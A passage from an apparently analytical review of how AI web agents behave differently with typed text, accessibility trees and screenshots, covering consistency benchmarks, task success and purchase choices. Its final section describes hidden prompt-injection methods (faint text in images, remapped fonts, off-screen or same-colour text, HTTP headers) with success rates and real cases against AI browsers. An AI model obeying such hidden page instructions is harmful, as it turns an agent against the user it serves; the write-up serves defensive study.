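| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 82.3% | 47.0% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6% | 98.0% | 29.5% | 25.3% |

Even GPT-5-mini, the most consistent model, failed in at least one form on 8.7% of the questions it could solve in another. Phi-4, a weaker model, solved 85.9% of the GSM-Symbolic problems in at least one form but only 36.7% in all three.

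A model can be about equally accurate with text and images and still often answer the same question differently in each form. On the new puzzles, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% with text, 62.0% with images and 61.3% with a mixture of the two, but it gave the same answer in all three forms on only 39.3% of the puzzles.

The very low rates partly reflect weak models rather than sensitivity to pictures. A model that can't solve a problem may give a different wrong number each time, and the scoring counts answers in the wrong format as incorrect. The four sets also have equal weight in the average, so 150 hard puzzles can lower it substantially. InternVL3-14B had an RER of 93.8% on ARC but 50.7% on the puzzles.

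van Sprang and colleagues ran each form only once, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs. They also turned reasoning off or to its minimum in the newer commercial models, which may make those models look less consistent than they are in normal use.

Most models did better with text, and the advantage was statistically significant in the data as a whole. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had one of the largest gaps, solving 79.4% of the GSM-Symbolic problems from text and 50.5% from images. InternVL3-14B, however, did slightly better with images on all three of the older question sets.

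### Colour, resolution and font

REST+ tests whether the appearance of text affects a model's answers. It presents each of 1,085 MMLU questions as ten pictures. Nine combine three fonts with three resolutions, and the tenth uses coloured type. Consistency is harder to achieve than in REST because many more answers have to match. GPT-5-mini's RER on MMLU was 85.8% in REST but 67.6% in REST+. The highest RER in REST+ was 72.1%, by InternVL3-14B.

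Lower resolution reduced RER for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, but for different reasons. When the resolution fell from 200 to 50 DPI, Claude Haiku 4.5's RER dropped from 76.3% to 53.6%, and the share of pictures it transcribed correctly dropped from 94.3% to 57.4%. On the pictures it could transcribe, its RER was no lower at 50 DPI than at 200, so misreading explains the drop. GPT-5-mini's RER fell from 84.0% to 75.1% even on pictures it had transcribed correctly. This matters for agents because software often shrinks a screenshot before passing it to the model.

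The evidence on colour is weaker. Every model did better with at least one colour than with black type at the same resolution, most often red or yellow. But van Sprang and colleagues showed each question in only one of six colours, so each colour covers about 180 questions, the same ones for every model. If the questions in red happened to be easy, all the models would appear to read red better. A fairer test would show each question in every colour.

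Font made little difference in REST+. For most models, accuracy varied by less than two percentage points between a standard font, a typewriter font and a cursive one. However, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading, Not Thinking* that font alone could change accuracy by up to 38 points, with a handwriting font lowering it the most. They suggest the results differ because they measured accuracy while REST+ measured consistency, but van Sprang and colleagues also reported REST+ accuracy for each font. A more likely reason is that the handwriting font was less like ordinary print than any font in REST+. Since most websites use ordinary print, the REST+ result is probably the better guide for them.

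### Why the answers differ

#### Misreading

Removing the questions that models had misread barely changed the REST results, which suggests that misreading was not the main reason the models answered typed and pictured text differently. GPT-5-mini's RER stayed at 90.7%, and Gemma-3-4B's rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%, even though it had misread about one question in six.

The check is incomplete because the model transcribes the picture in one run and solves the problem in another. It may read less carefully when it has a problem to solve than when it only has to transcribe. Legibility also still matters in other tests. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which compares typed and pictured questions, found an average gap of 15.2 points on knowledge questions without other images and traced some of the errors to poorly rendered text.

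In REST, telling models to transcribe the picture before answering the question helped some and hurt others, which suggests that misreading is not the whole problem. GPT-5-mini gained about one point on each question set. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gained 9.1 points on GSM-Symbolic but lost 5.3 on the puzzles, and a small DeepSeek model lost 13.1 points on MMLU.

Sun and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which the model transcribes the picture in one run and receives the transcript as typed text in a second. On GSM8K, an older set of word problems, this raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.9%. But it lowered GPT-5.2's from 96.5% to 68.2%, although that model scored 95.8% on the original text. The transcripts probably omitted or altered something the task needed. The number of transcription errors hardly predicted accuracy (r = 0.16), and Sun and colleagues suggest that a few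 critical characters, such as an operator, may matter more than the total. Transcription therefore replaces one source of error with another, and a strong model may gain little from it.

#### Memorised questions

MMLU, ARC and similar question sets have been online as text for years. A model that has memorised some of the answers may recall them more easily from typed words than from a picture. But most models were also inconsistent on the new puzzles, so memorisation can't be the only cause.

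Memorisation may still explain part of text's advantage. On average, the 15 models score about six points higher with text than with images on MMLU, but only one point higher on the puzzles, where six models did better with the image. van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models inherently do better with text, but these figures only weakly support that. The smaller gap on the puzzles could also have other causes, since they are shorter and use fewer symbols than exam questions.

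#### The number of image tokens

A picture of a question usually takes more tokens than the typed words, and long inputs can make models less accurate. Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) tested this effect in *TokenSwap*. Their benchmark replaces individual words in MMLU questions with pictures of the things they name, such as a picture of playing cards for the word "cards". Accuracy fell by 19.6 points on average across 42 models. When the researchers restored the words and added blank white images of the same size, accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only score, so the extra length did not cause the drop.

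The REST+ results agree. InternVL3-14B used about 1,600 tokens for each picture and 168 for the text, yet it was the most consistent model. At the lowest resolution, Qwen2.5-VL-32B used fewer tokens for the picture than for the text and was 1.8 points more accurate with the picture. For many models, lowering the resolution reduces both the token count and the visible detail, so the resolution results can't separate their effects.

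Hua and colleagues also replaced the words with pictures of the same words. The gap was much smaller than with pictures of objects, which suggests that recognising objects causes most of the loss in their benchmark. An agent reading a screenshot has to read words and recognise objects, since a search button may show the word "Search" or a magnifying glass.

#### Less reasoning from pictures

Sun and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that models reason less when a problem is in a picture. After examining more than 5,000 errors, they found that most of the models wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter for images than for text, often without working through the steps. Calculation and formatting errors were more common with images, but conceptual errors were not.

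Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9% of the GSM8K problems when both the problem and the instruction were in the picture, but only 4.5% when the instruction was typed and the problem was in the picture. Misreading the picture is a hard way to explain this gap, because the model had to read the same problems from a picture both times. The layout of the prompt must have changed how it responded.

To test the idea, Sun and colleagues trained two open models on pictures of the problems, paired with the reasoning each model had written for the typed versions. Accuracy on images rose to match or exceed accuracy on text, and the models also improved on question sets outside the training data. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because the gap closed when the researchers changed the supposed cause.

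That can't be the full explanation, because the models in REST were still inconsistent when told to reason step by step in every form. Hua and colleagues also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably narrow the gap, which grew by about three points for one small Qwen model and shrank by about as much for a larger one. Models trained to reason at length before answering had an average gap of 10.1 points, against 25.5 for the others. Training seems to help more than instructions do, but these models may also differ in other ways, such as how well they recognise images.

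#### Separate internal representations

A model turns both words and images into long lists of numbers called representations. If the word "dog" and a picture of a dog have very different representations, the model may treat them as different things. To measure this similarity in the open models, van Sprang and colleagues used 1,000 photographs of objects, pictures of the objects' written names, and the typed names. They counted how often a picture's representation was most similar to that of the correct typed name. Models that scored well also tended to have a high RER.

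The correlation is across different models, and a better-trained model could score well on both measures without one causing the other. Van Sprang and colleagues leave the question of cause open, but propose testing it by training a model to make its representations more similar and checking whether its answers become more consistent.

Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, intervened inside the model instead. They compared audio with images rather than text with images, and used three open models, so their results may not carry over to web pages. The models answered the same multiple-choice questions from a sound and from a picture, and their two answers differed on 23% to 70% of the questions, depending on model and task.

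Cho and Park looked at the representation at the point where the model picks its answer. They found a small set of directions in it that encoded the chosen answer. Changing the representation by a large amount along these directions changed at least 82% of the answers. Two other directions helped predict whether the answers from sound and picture would differ, with roughly 64% to 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the representation along those two directions changed at most 5% of the answers.

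A further test used questions on which the sound and the picture had led to the same answer. Shifting the answer directions for only one of the two inputs made the answers disagree on 77% to 100% of these questions, compared with 5% to 25% when the same shift was applied to both.

This calls for caution about the REST correlation, because a feature that predicts disagreement may not cause it. Cho and Park's intervention doesn't show why models disagree in ordinary use either. Shifting a representation far enough along a direction that encodes the answer will change the answer, and the shifts that worked best were 40 times the normal spread. With small shifts, changing both inputs created more disagreement than changing one. The experiment shows where disagreement can arise inside the model, but what moves the representation there when nobody intervenes is still unknown.

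### Where newer models stand

The models tested in REST are now old, and no published test appears to have given the strongest models of late 2026 the same questions as text and as images. The nearest evidence comes from models released about a year earlier. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 scored 92.3% on typed MMLU questions and 90.9% on pictured ones, and the gaps on three other question sets were just as small. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest gap in the *TokenSwap* benchmark, at 4.2 points, even though the pictures there showed objects rather than words. The best models may now lose little accuracy when they read clean printed text from an image. Their answers to individual questions could still differ more than their scores, as GPT-4o-mini's did.

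Tests of late-2026 models mostly measure vision alone. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the main score estimates how often a model would answer all four correctly four times each. One mistake in the 16 attempts fails the group. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, but its main score was 92.4%.

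All of the top nine models were less reliable on groups with images, scoring 64% to 89% on them and 83% to 97% on text-only groups. GPT-6.2 Astra lost eight points, while Claude Fable 5.1, which ranked lower, lost 46. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, though questions with images made up 58% of the test. The two most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. Models also had difficulty with partly hidden objects, which matters when a banner covers half a button on a page.

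More reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score rose by 42.4 points on mathematical tasks but by only 3.1 on visual ones. Sun and colleagues' remedy may therefore work for word problems in pictures but not for finding a small control on a crowded screen.

These results don't show how much switching between text and pictures would matter, because the text and image questions are different. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be on everyday pictures.

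*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) selected its questions even more strictly, removing those that models could already solve. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, solved 65.6% of the remaining questions in at least one of three tries. It solved 58.0% of the questions about reading text and 27.5% of those about counting. The low scores show that hard cases remain, but they don't measure how often a model misreads an ordinary page.

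Newer models beat people at some visual tasks. On *FlowBench* (2026) questions about real scenes, such as which of two objects is closer, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than the human participants in every category. People did better on simulated scenes. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions, but it shows that these models' vision is uneven rather than uniformly poor.

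### From answering questions to clicking

In question answering, a model can give different answers to the same question depending on whether the content is typed or pictured, even when it transcribes the picture correctly. A tester who has confirmed that an agent can read every label in a screenshot therefore still has to check how the agent uses those labels.

The size of the effect is harder to apply to screenshots, which include layout, icons and whatever else is on the screen as well as the page's text. In Sun and colleagues' tests with Wikipedia, GPT-5.2 answered 97.5% of questions correctly from a typed passage, but 85.5% from a typed instruction and a screenshot of the page, an input close to what many agents receive. But when the picture contained only the original passage, the seven models did about five points better on average than with typed text. Much of the loss with screenshots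 may therefore come from the rest of the page, or from differences between the page and the passage, rather than from the use of a picture.

The result was the opposite for scientific papers, where GPT-5.2 scored 77.3% from images of the pages and 51.9% from the text. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen many such documents in training. On web pages, models could do better with either the text or the picture, depending on the site's design and what they have seen before.

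An agent also has to turn its answer into an action, and a page may have dozens of links and buttons to choose from, compared with four options in a multiple-choice question. With a screenshot, the model may also have to give coordinates, so mistakes about position could matter more than in an exam. The kind of picture matters too, at least in a chess test by van Sprang and colleagues. GPT-5-mini answered yes-or-no questions about a chess position with 96.4% accuracy from text, 94.0% from a clean diagram and 61.5% from a photograph. A screenshot is more like the diagram, although pages often contain photographs.

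An early mistake can also affect the later steps of a task, but an agent can scroll, zoom in or go back, which none of these tests allowed. The error rate on single questions could therefore overstate or understate the failures in a full task.

Exam questions have one correct answer, but a shopper may be happy with any of several lamps. Whether the agent gets the page as text or as a picture could therefore change which shop gets the sale without changing the agent's success rate.

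## Ordinary tasks and purchases under different views

Even without an attacker, an agent may fail a task in one view because it can't find or operate the right control. To find out whether the view also changes what an agent buys, a tester has to offer it several acceptable products and count its choices in each view.

### Task success by view

In two benchmarks from 2026, models completed more tasks from the accessibility tree than from screenshots. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) has 135 office tasks, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment, set in imitations of a hospital's patient records, two insurers' portals and a fax service. The agent has to get every part of a task right, with about 13 parts per task on average. *A11y-Compressor* used 358 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop programs such as a browser, an email client and a spreadsheet.

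| Model | What it received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tree, in the benchmark's software | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screenshots, in the benchmark's software | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screenshots, in Anthropic's own tool | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Tree | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Compressed tree | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Screenshots | 7.0% |

In the benchmark's software, Claude Opus 4.6 did 37 points better with the tree than with screenshots, but the view doesn't explain the whole gap. Anthropic's tool also uses screenshots, and the model's success rate more than doubled with it. GPT-5.4's success rate likewise rose from 5.9% to 26.7% with OpenAI's tool. Working from screenshots in the benchmark's software, Claude Opus 4.6 got 88.5% of the information-finding parts right but only 23.4% of the form-filling parts. With Anthropic's tool, it got 88.9% of the form-filling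 parts right. Apparently the model could read most of the screens, and much of the loss came from how the benchmark's software let it act.

The available actions differed too. An agent with the tree could go back, download a file or upload one with a single command, while an agent with screenshots had to use clicks and keystrokes. The tree was also unusually helpful because each element had a stable identifier of the kind developers add for automated tests. Bedi and colleagues warn that real hospital and insurance sites don't usually expose these. They ran each task only once, so their results can't be used to calculate excess disagreement.

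In *A11y-Compressor*, the accessibility tree's advantage over screenshots varied by program. Qwen3-VL-32B completed 2 of 44 Chrome tasks from screenshots and 8 from the tree, but with either view it completed 10.8% of the tasks that involved several programs. A task counted as complete if either of two tries succeeded, which raises all the rates and hides differences between the tries.

The compressed tree removes duplicates, shortens long text, separates dialogs from the background and groups elements by region. It used about a fifth of the tokens and added 5.1 points, while switching from screenshots to the ordinary tree added 8.6 points. None of its three stages alone improved the overall success rate.

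Giving an agent both views may not help. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 13 of 104 runs on a calendar site with the tree alone, and in 9 of 105 when it also had a screenshot. The difference was not significant, with a 95% interval from about −12 to +4 percentage points. All of these models are older than the best of late 2026, so current gaps may differ.

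### A dialog that blocks the page

In one task in *A11y-Compressor*, an agent failed with both the screenshot and the ordinary accessibility tree, but for different reasons. The task began on a flight-booking page blocked by a privacy consent dialog. With the screenshot, the model recognised the dialog but gave inaccurate coordinates, and it kept missing the controls until it ran out of steps. With the tree, it didn't recognise that the dialog blocked the page and tried to use the controls behind it.

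Both runs failed. The agent with the screenshot made the right decision but couldn't carry it out, and more accurate clicking would have helped. The agent with the tree made the wrong decision, and its input lacked the information it needed about which elements were in front.

To add this information to the compressed tree, the software compares the current tree with the previous step's tree. If new elements appear while the rest of the screen stays the same, it treats them as a dialog. It also looks for words such as "cookie". With this view, the model first tried to close the dialog, then turned on the toggles it needed, confirmed, and continued with the task. A success rate would not normally show whether the user wanted those privacy settings turned on.

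### Different routes through the same page

An agent with screenshots may have to scroll to a button that the full tree already lists. Bedi and colleagues told their tree agent that scrolling would rarely reveal anything new. Benchmarks limit the length of a run, so the extra scrolling can cause a failure. *A11y-Compressor* allowed 15 steps per try, so an agent could run out even if every step was correct.

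*Whose Agent Are You?* recorded the mouse and keyboard events of six agents on a specially built site, over 30 runs each. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents, which work from screenshots, moved the mouse and typed text one character at a time. Skyvern, which combines screenshots with a list of page elements, filled in the field without keystrokes. On a site that reacts to individual keystrokes, these agents may see different pages.

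One test page had a button that appeared only when the mouse was over a panel. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. Both read the page's structure, which can include a button before it appears on screen. Skyvern ran the same model and also reads part of the structure, but it didn't click the button. The agents' software differs in other ways too, so how they view the page is only one possible explanation.

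In a shop, the view can determine which products an agent considers. An agent with the full tree can compare 40 lamps at once, while an agent with screenshots may buy one of the first six without scrolling to the rest. The view can also leave out details the user asked for. *DeepShop* (2025), a benchmark for shopping agents, reports that agents that read HTML often missed a product's colour. Agents that used set-of-marks had trouble applying filters such as a minimum rating, because the software that marked up the screenshot left out areas such as customer reviews. If the user asked for a blue lamp and the agent buys a red one because it missed the colour, the purchase reflects an error rather than a different preference.

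### Two products side by side

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an audit from October 2026, measured in money how strongly a seller's claim affects a model's choice. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a claim, or cue, to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If $S(g)$ is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product with the cue at a price premium of $g$, the cue's price-equivalent is

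$$\text{PE} = \inf\{\,g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\}$$

The audit measured a cue's effect as the smallest price premium that cancels it. For GPT-4o, the audit's main model, a sentence describing headphones as a best-seller with over 10,000 buyers offset a premium of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair. Each product came first in half of the trials, so that a preference for the first option would not be mistaken for an effect of the cue.

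The researchers also presented the two product cards side by side in a single image, this time with a more attractive product photo as the cue. At equal prices, the model chose the first option in 100% of trials, so the researchers couldn't measure what the photo was worth.

Models preferred the first option with text as well as with images. When the cards were typed and there was no cue, they chose it in nearly every equal-price trial. The audit's overall figure for GPT-4o with text is much lower, at 56.3%, but the comparison isn't fair because that figure includes trials in which a cue or a price difference decided the choice.

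A lower price overcame this preference more easily with text than with the image. With text, GPT-4o stopped favouring the first option once it cost about 1% more. With the image, it still chose the first option in 89% of trials when the prices differed by 5%, and in 78% when they differed by 30%.

These rates are more striking than they look, because the more expensive product came first in only half of the trials. A model that always bought the cheaper product would choose the first option 50% of the time. To reach 89%, the model must have chosen the more expensive product in at least 78% of the trials in which it came first. The same calculation for other price gaps gives these limits:

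| Price difference | Image: more expensive product chosen when first | Text: more expensive product chosen when first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | at least 78% | at most about 6% |
| 10% | at least 70% | at most about 2% |
| 30% | at least 56% | about 0% |

The image cards had photos and the text cards didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the view. The model responded to price in the image, so it could read at least some of the prices. The audit can't show whether it misread the others or gave them less weight.

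Changing the format of text can also affect choices. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI, returns a choice with a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. When Buecheler and colleagues gave it the cards in a chat prompt, the best-seller sentence offset a price premium of 2.0% for headphones and 1.6% for coffee machines. When they gave it the same cards as a structured object, the sentence offset 10.8% for headphones and more than 26%, the highest premium they tested, for coffee machines. On a $130 pair of headphones, the premium it offset rose from about $2.60 to about $14.

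The increase for headphones may partly come from the way the measure works. In the chat format, Jev accepted a premium of up to 10.3% for the best-seller when it came first, but only 1.2% when it came second. At premiums between those two, Jev chose the best-seller in about half of trials. A slight change in behaviour could therefore move the price-equivalent from about 1% to about 10%. Rewording the task alone moved it between 1.8% and 7.0%. This can't explain the result for coffee machines, where Jev accepted a premium of at most 8.0% in the chat format, even when the best-seller came first.

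### Eight products as a page or a list

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison with an imitation shop whose page showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, and gave the model either a screenshot of the page or a list of the same details, without photos, in JSON (a text format for structured data).

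An "Overall Pick" badge had a much larger effect in the list. The table shows how often each model would choose a product with the badge if it chose that product 10% of the time without it.

| Model | Screenshot | List |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.6% | 72.7% |

A "Sponsored" tag lowered GPT-4.1's rate from 10% to 8.0% with the screenshot and to 1.8% with the list. Raising a product's rating by 0.1 stars increased Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 10% to 15.4% with the screenshot and to 22.7% with the list.

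An item's position affected the models' choices in both views, but the favoured position differed between views. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle of the top row on the page and first place in the list. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third place in the list. Telling the models to ignore position reduced the effect in some cases but did not remove it.

The instructions also differed between the views. The model had to explain its reasoning before choosing from the screenshot, but with the list it had to choose first and then give a brief reason. This could account for some of the difference in the badge's effect.

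### Colour, size and position on the screen

A page's appearance can also influence an agent's choice, and plain text may not convey that appearance. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR. They changed the styling of the first item on each page but not the HTML content. Four agents that work from screenshots then browsed the pages by scrolling and clicking, with 50 trials for each of 48 changes.

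Giving the item a coloured background raised its click rate by 11.7 percentage points on average. With an orange background, the rate for OpenAI's computer-use agent rose from 36.4% to 49.6%. A coloured background could also lower the rate. GLM-4.1v-9B clicked the item in 28% of trials originally, 77% with a green background and 6% with a purple one. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate rose from 32% to 68% when the item's card was 1.5 times as large.

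Moving the item away from the top usually reduced clicks on it. On the Booking page, UI-TARS 7B chose the item in 18% of trials when it was first and in none when it was in the middle. Blurring the whole card also reduced clicks, but blurring only the photo usually had little effect, which suggests that the agents relied mainly on the card's text. Fonts and text colour made little difference on average, except for UI-TARS 7B, whose five highest click rates all came from changes of font or font size.

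Yu and colleagues didn't test agents that read text. But changing the background colour can't affect an agent that reads only a tree of roles and labels, because that tree doesn't include the colour. A tree that lists coordinates would still record a card's larger size. A shop could use these effects deliberately, as manipulative designs do, and they might work only on agents that see the screen.

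### Misreading or a different preference

The studies differ in how far they kept the content the same:

| Study | What changed | Was the content the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | View, actions and some instructions | Same sites and tasks, but the tree covered the whole page |
| *A11y-Compressor* | View | Same tasks, but the ordinary tree didn't show what was in front |
| Buecheler and colleagues, image and text | View and product photos | No |
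| Buecheler and colleagues, Jev | Text format | Yes |
| Allouah and colleagues | View, photos and order of reasoning | Yes, apart from the photos |
| Yu and colleagues | Styling, with screenshots throughout | Yes |

The two task benchmarks measure competence because they score whether the agent did what the user asked. A shopping test can also measure competence if only one choice is right. Allouah and colleagues showed models screenshots of otherwise identical products, one slightly cheaper, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest in about 9% of trials. Running the same trials with the text list would show how many of these mistakes came from reading the screenshot.

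The effects of styling are harder to classify. If enlarging a product's card brings it more clicks, the agent's preference or attention has probably changed, because the product information was already available. A blurred card may get fewer clicks because the agent can't read it, and an item at the end of the page may get fewer because the agent never saw it. UI-TARS 7B mentioned the item in its written reasoning in 56% of trials when it was first on the page, but in 29% when it was last.

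The results for the "Overall Pick" badge allow a rough check on whether screenshots change preferences or only make choices noisier. Allouah and colleagues fitted a standard choice model, which gives each product $j$ a score $U_j$ and a probability of being chosen:

$$P_j = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

The score combines weights for the badge, the logarithm of the price and the other attributes. If screenshots only made choices more random, all of the weights would shrink by about the same factor and their ratios would stay the same. The ratio of the badge's weight to the price's weight shows how much more a product with the badge could cost before it lost its advantage:

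$$\text{price increase offset by the badge} = e^{\,b_{\text{badge}}/|b_{\text{price}}|} - 1$$

| Model | Screenshot | List |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 168% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 178% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 138% | 253% |

For all three models, the badge offset a larger price increase in the list than in the screenshot, so a general increase in noise can't explain the difference. The models' preferences may have changed, or they may have overlooked the badge in the screenshot more often than they misread the price. A tester could check for overlooked badges by asking the agent which ones it sees.

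The difference was much smaller when Allouah and colleagues also told the models to ignore position and said that the user was price sensitive. The badge then offset a price increase of at most about 4% when the models saw the screenshot and 13% when they saw the list. Agents may rely on badges mainly when the user hasn't said what matters, so clearer instructions could make their purchases depend less on the view.

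## Instructions the user cannot see on the page

Nobody had tampered with the pages in the tests so far. But anyone who controls part of a page's content can deliberately make its views differ by placing an instruction where an agent will read it and the user won't see it. The view an agent reads determines which of these instructions can reach it.

### Which agents receive the text

Some hidden text, such as a comment in the code or white letters on a white background, reaches only agents that read text. An agent that works from screenshots misses it, just as the user does.

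Other text reaches only agents that read screenshots. If an image contains words in a colour very close to their background, a person may overlook them while a model reads them. An agent that reads the page's code finds only the image's file name.

Both kinds of agent may be able to read an instruction that is written as ordinary page text but is too faint for the user to see. The text is in the page's code and accessibility tree, and a model may also make it out in the screenshot. Comparing the agent's views of such a page would reveal no conflict, because they all contain the instruction.

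The table shows what each view usually contains before builders trim or filter it further.

| How the text is hidden | HTML | Plain text or Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment or metadata | yes, unless the builder removes it | rarely | no | no |
| Styled not to display | yes | often | no | no |
| Tiny type | yes | yes | usually | too small to read |
| Same colour as the background | yes | yes | yes | no |
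| Nearly the same colour | yes | yes | yes | if the model can read it |
| Positioned off the screen | yes | yes | yes, unless the builder filters by visibility | no |
| Covered by another element | yes | yes | usually | no |
| Remapped font | stored characters | stored characters | stored characters | the shapes drawn |
| Accessibility label | yes | sometimes, for images | yes | no |
| Faint words inside an image | no | no | no | if the model can read it |

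Instructions in accessibility labels are a special case, because a blind user with a screen reader would hear them even though a sighted user never sees them. A page's plain text can include more than its accessibility tree does, because software that only strips the tags also discards the style rules that hide some paragraphs, so those paragraphs appear in the text.

Published attacks use several of these routes, and *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the views that six of them reach. One attack adds a nearly transparent element, which can appear in the screenshot, the tree and the HTML, but not in the text list that some agents receive with set-of-marks. It succeeded in up to 70% of cases. Another changes the page's pixels too slightly for people to notice. It succeeded in up to 99.9% of cases, but the attacker needs the model's internal weights, which the makers of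 commercial models keep secret. A third alters a product photo so that captioning software describes it wrongly, and the agent then reads a caption that was never in the code or on the screen.

### Faint text in screenshots

In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published by the browser company Brave on October 21, 2025, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Users can take a screenshot of a page and ask Comet's assistant questions about it. The assistant read nearly invisible words in the screenshot and treated them as commands, which it could carry out with the browser's tools. Chaikin and Sahib suspected that OCR had extracted the words, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet's code isn't public. They had reported the problem to Perplexity on October 1. They show that the attack can work but give no success rate.

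They also tested Fellou, another AI browser, which resisted hidden instructions to some extent but followed visible ones. Fellou sent a page's content to its model as soon as the user asked it to open the site. A visible instruction may therefore work as well as a hidden one if the user has delegated the task and isn't looking at the page.

Text this faint can also make the attack fail. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) found that when text was blended into a picture until people couldn't see it, the model often didn't read it either, which made this the least effective method tested.

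The size of the text also affects whether a model follows an instruction in an image. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models documents as page images that contained an instruction to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. For Qwen3-VL-8B, enlarging the type from size 20 to 32 raised the instruction's success rate by more than 25 percentage points, and so did widening the image from 704 to 1,280 pixels. Shrinking a screenshot therefore gives some protection against small text, but at the lowest resolution the model also answered ordinary questions less accurately. Newer models may be more vulnerable if they can read more of the small text that people overlook.

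### Fonts that show different words

A font file maps each character code to a shape. The code for "a" normally maps to the shape "a", but a website can supply its own font that maps it to a different shape. The HTML, plain text and tree then contain one set of words while the screenshot shows another.

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, used such fonts to hide instructions from readers of web pages and PDF files. The models they tested, from the Claude 3 and GPT-4 generations, followed an instruction to promote a company's slogan in 47% of tests with web pages and 70% with PDFs. They followed an instruction to slant a political answer in 20% and 63% of tests, respectively. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) applied the same method to research papers given to language models for review. A person looking at the altered passage would see something like a copyright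 notice.

LayerX, a browser security company, tested the reverse case, in which only the user can see the harmful instructions. Its test page contained harmless fan fiction for software to read, but showed the user steps that would give an attacker control of the user's computer. In December 2025, LayerX asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether the page was safe, and none of them detected the threat. These assistants read the page's code without rendering the page. An agent with a screenshot would have received the same words as the user, so LayerX's conclusion that every AI system is exposed goes further than its test.

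Microsoft fixed the problem. Google first gave the report high priority, then closed it in January 2026 because the attack relied too much on persuading a person. Most of the other companies also considered the attack out of scope. A check that compares the page's text with OCR of the screen could catch both kinds of font attack.

### How common hidden instructions are on the web

Most of these results come from researchers' own test pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched real websites for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The search covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They checked the matches by hand, grouping similar ones. More than half of the matches in the archive were false alarms, such as tutorials about the attacks.

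That left 12,075 confirmed instances on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet servers, added 3,312 more, for a total of 15,387. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound, because the search missed subtle wording, other languages, text inside images, and pages that show an instruction only to AI visitors. Almost all the instances (99%) are attempts to override the model's task, but the choice of search phrases affects this figure, because many of the phrases were of that kind.

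About 70% of the instances were in parts of the server's response that a browser never draws:

| Where the text was | Share of instances | Views that can carry it |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 51% | none, only the raw response |
| Structured data, mostly for search engines | 13% | HTML, unless the builder removes it |
| Comments and metadata | 6% | HTML, unless the builder removes them |
| Elements of the page | 30% | HTML, often plain text and the tree, and the screenshot if legible |

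HTTP headers are technical details that a server sends before the page. They aren't part of the DOM, so an agent that receives pages through a browser normally never gets them. Half of the instances were in headers and so could affect only programs that fetch the raw response, such as crawlers. In Common Crawl alone, headers accounted for about 45% of instances.

Khodayari and colleagues checked whether a person could see the text in the 4,608 instances in page elements. In January 2026 they opened the pages in Chrome, waited 30 seconds for scripts to finish, found the text and inspected its element. They counted it as hidden if it was not displayed, tiny, clipped, covered, outside the window or too close in colour to its background. They found 2,703 hidden and 236 visible. In another 1,583 cases the text had disappeared since the page was archived, and the remaining 86 were on pages that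 wouldn't load. Including the instances in parts of the page that browsers never draw, about 87% of all instances were hidden.

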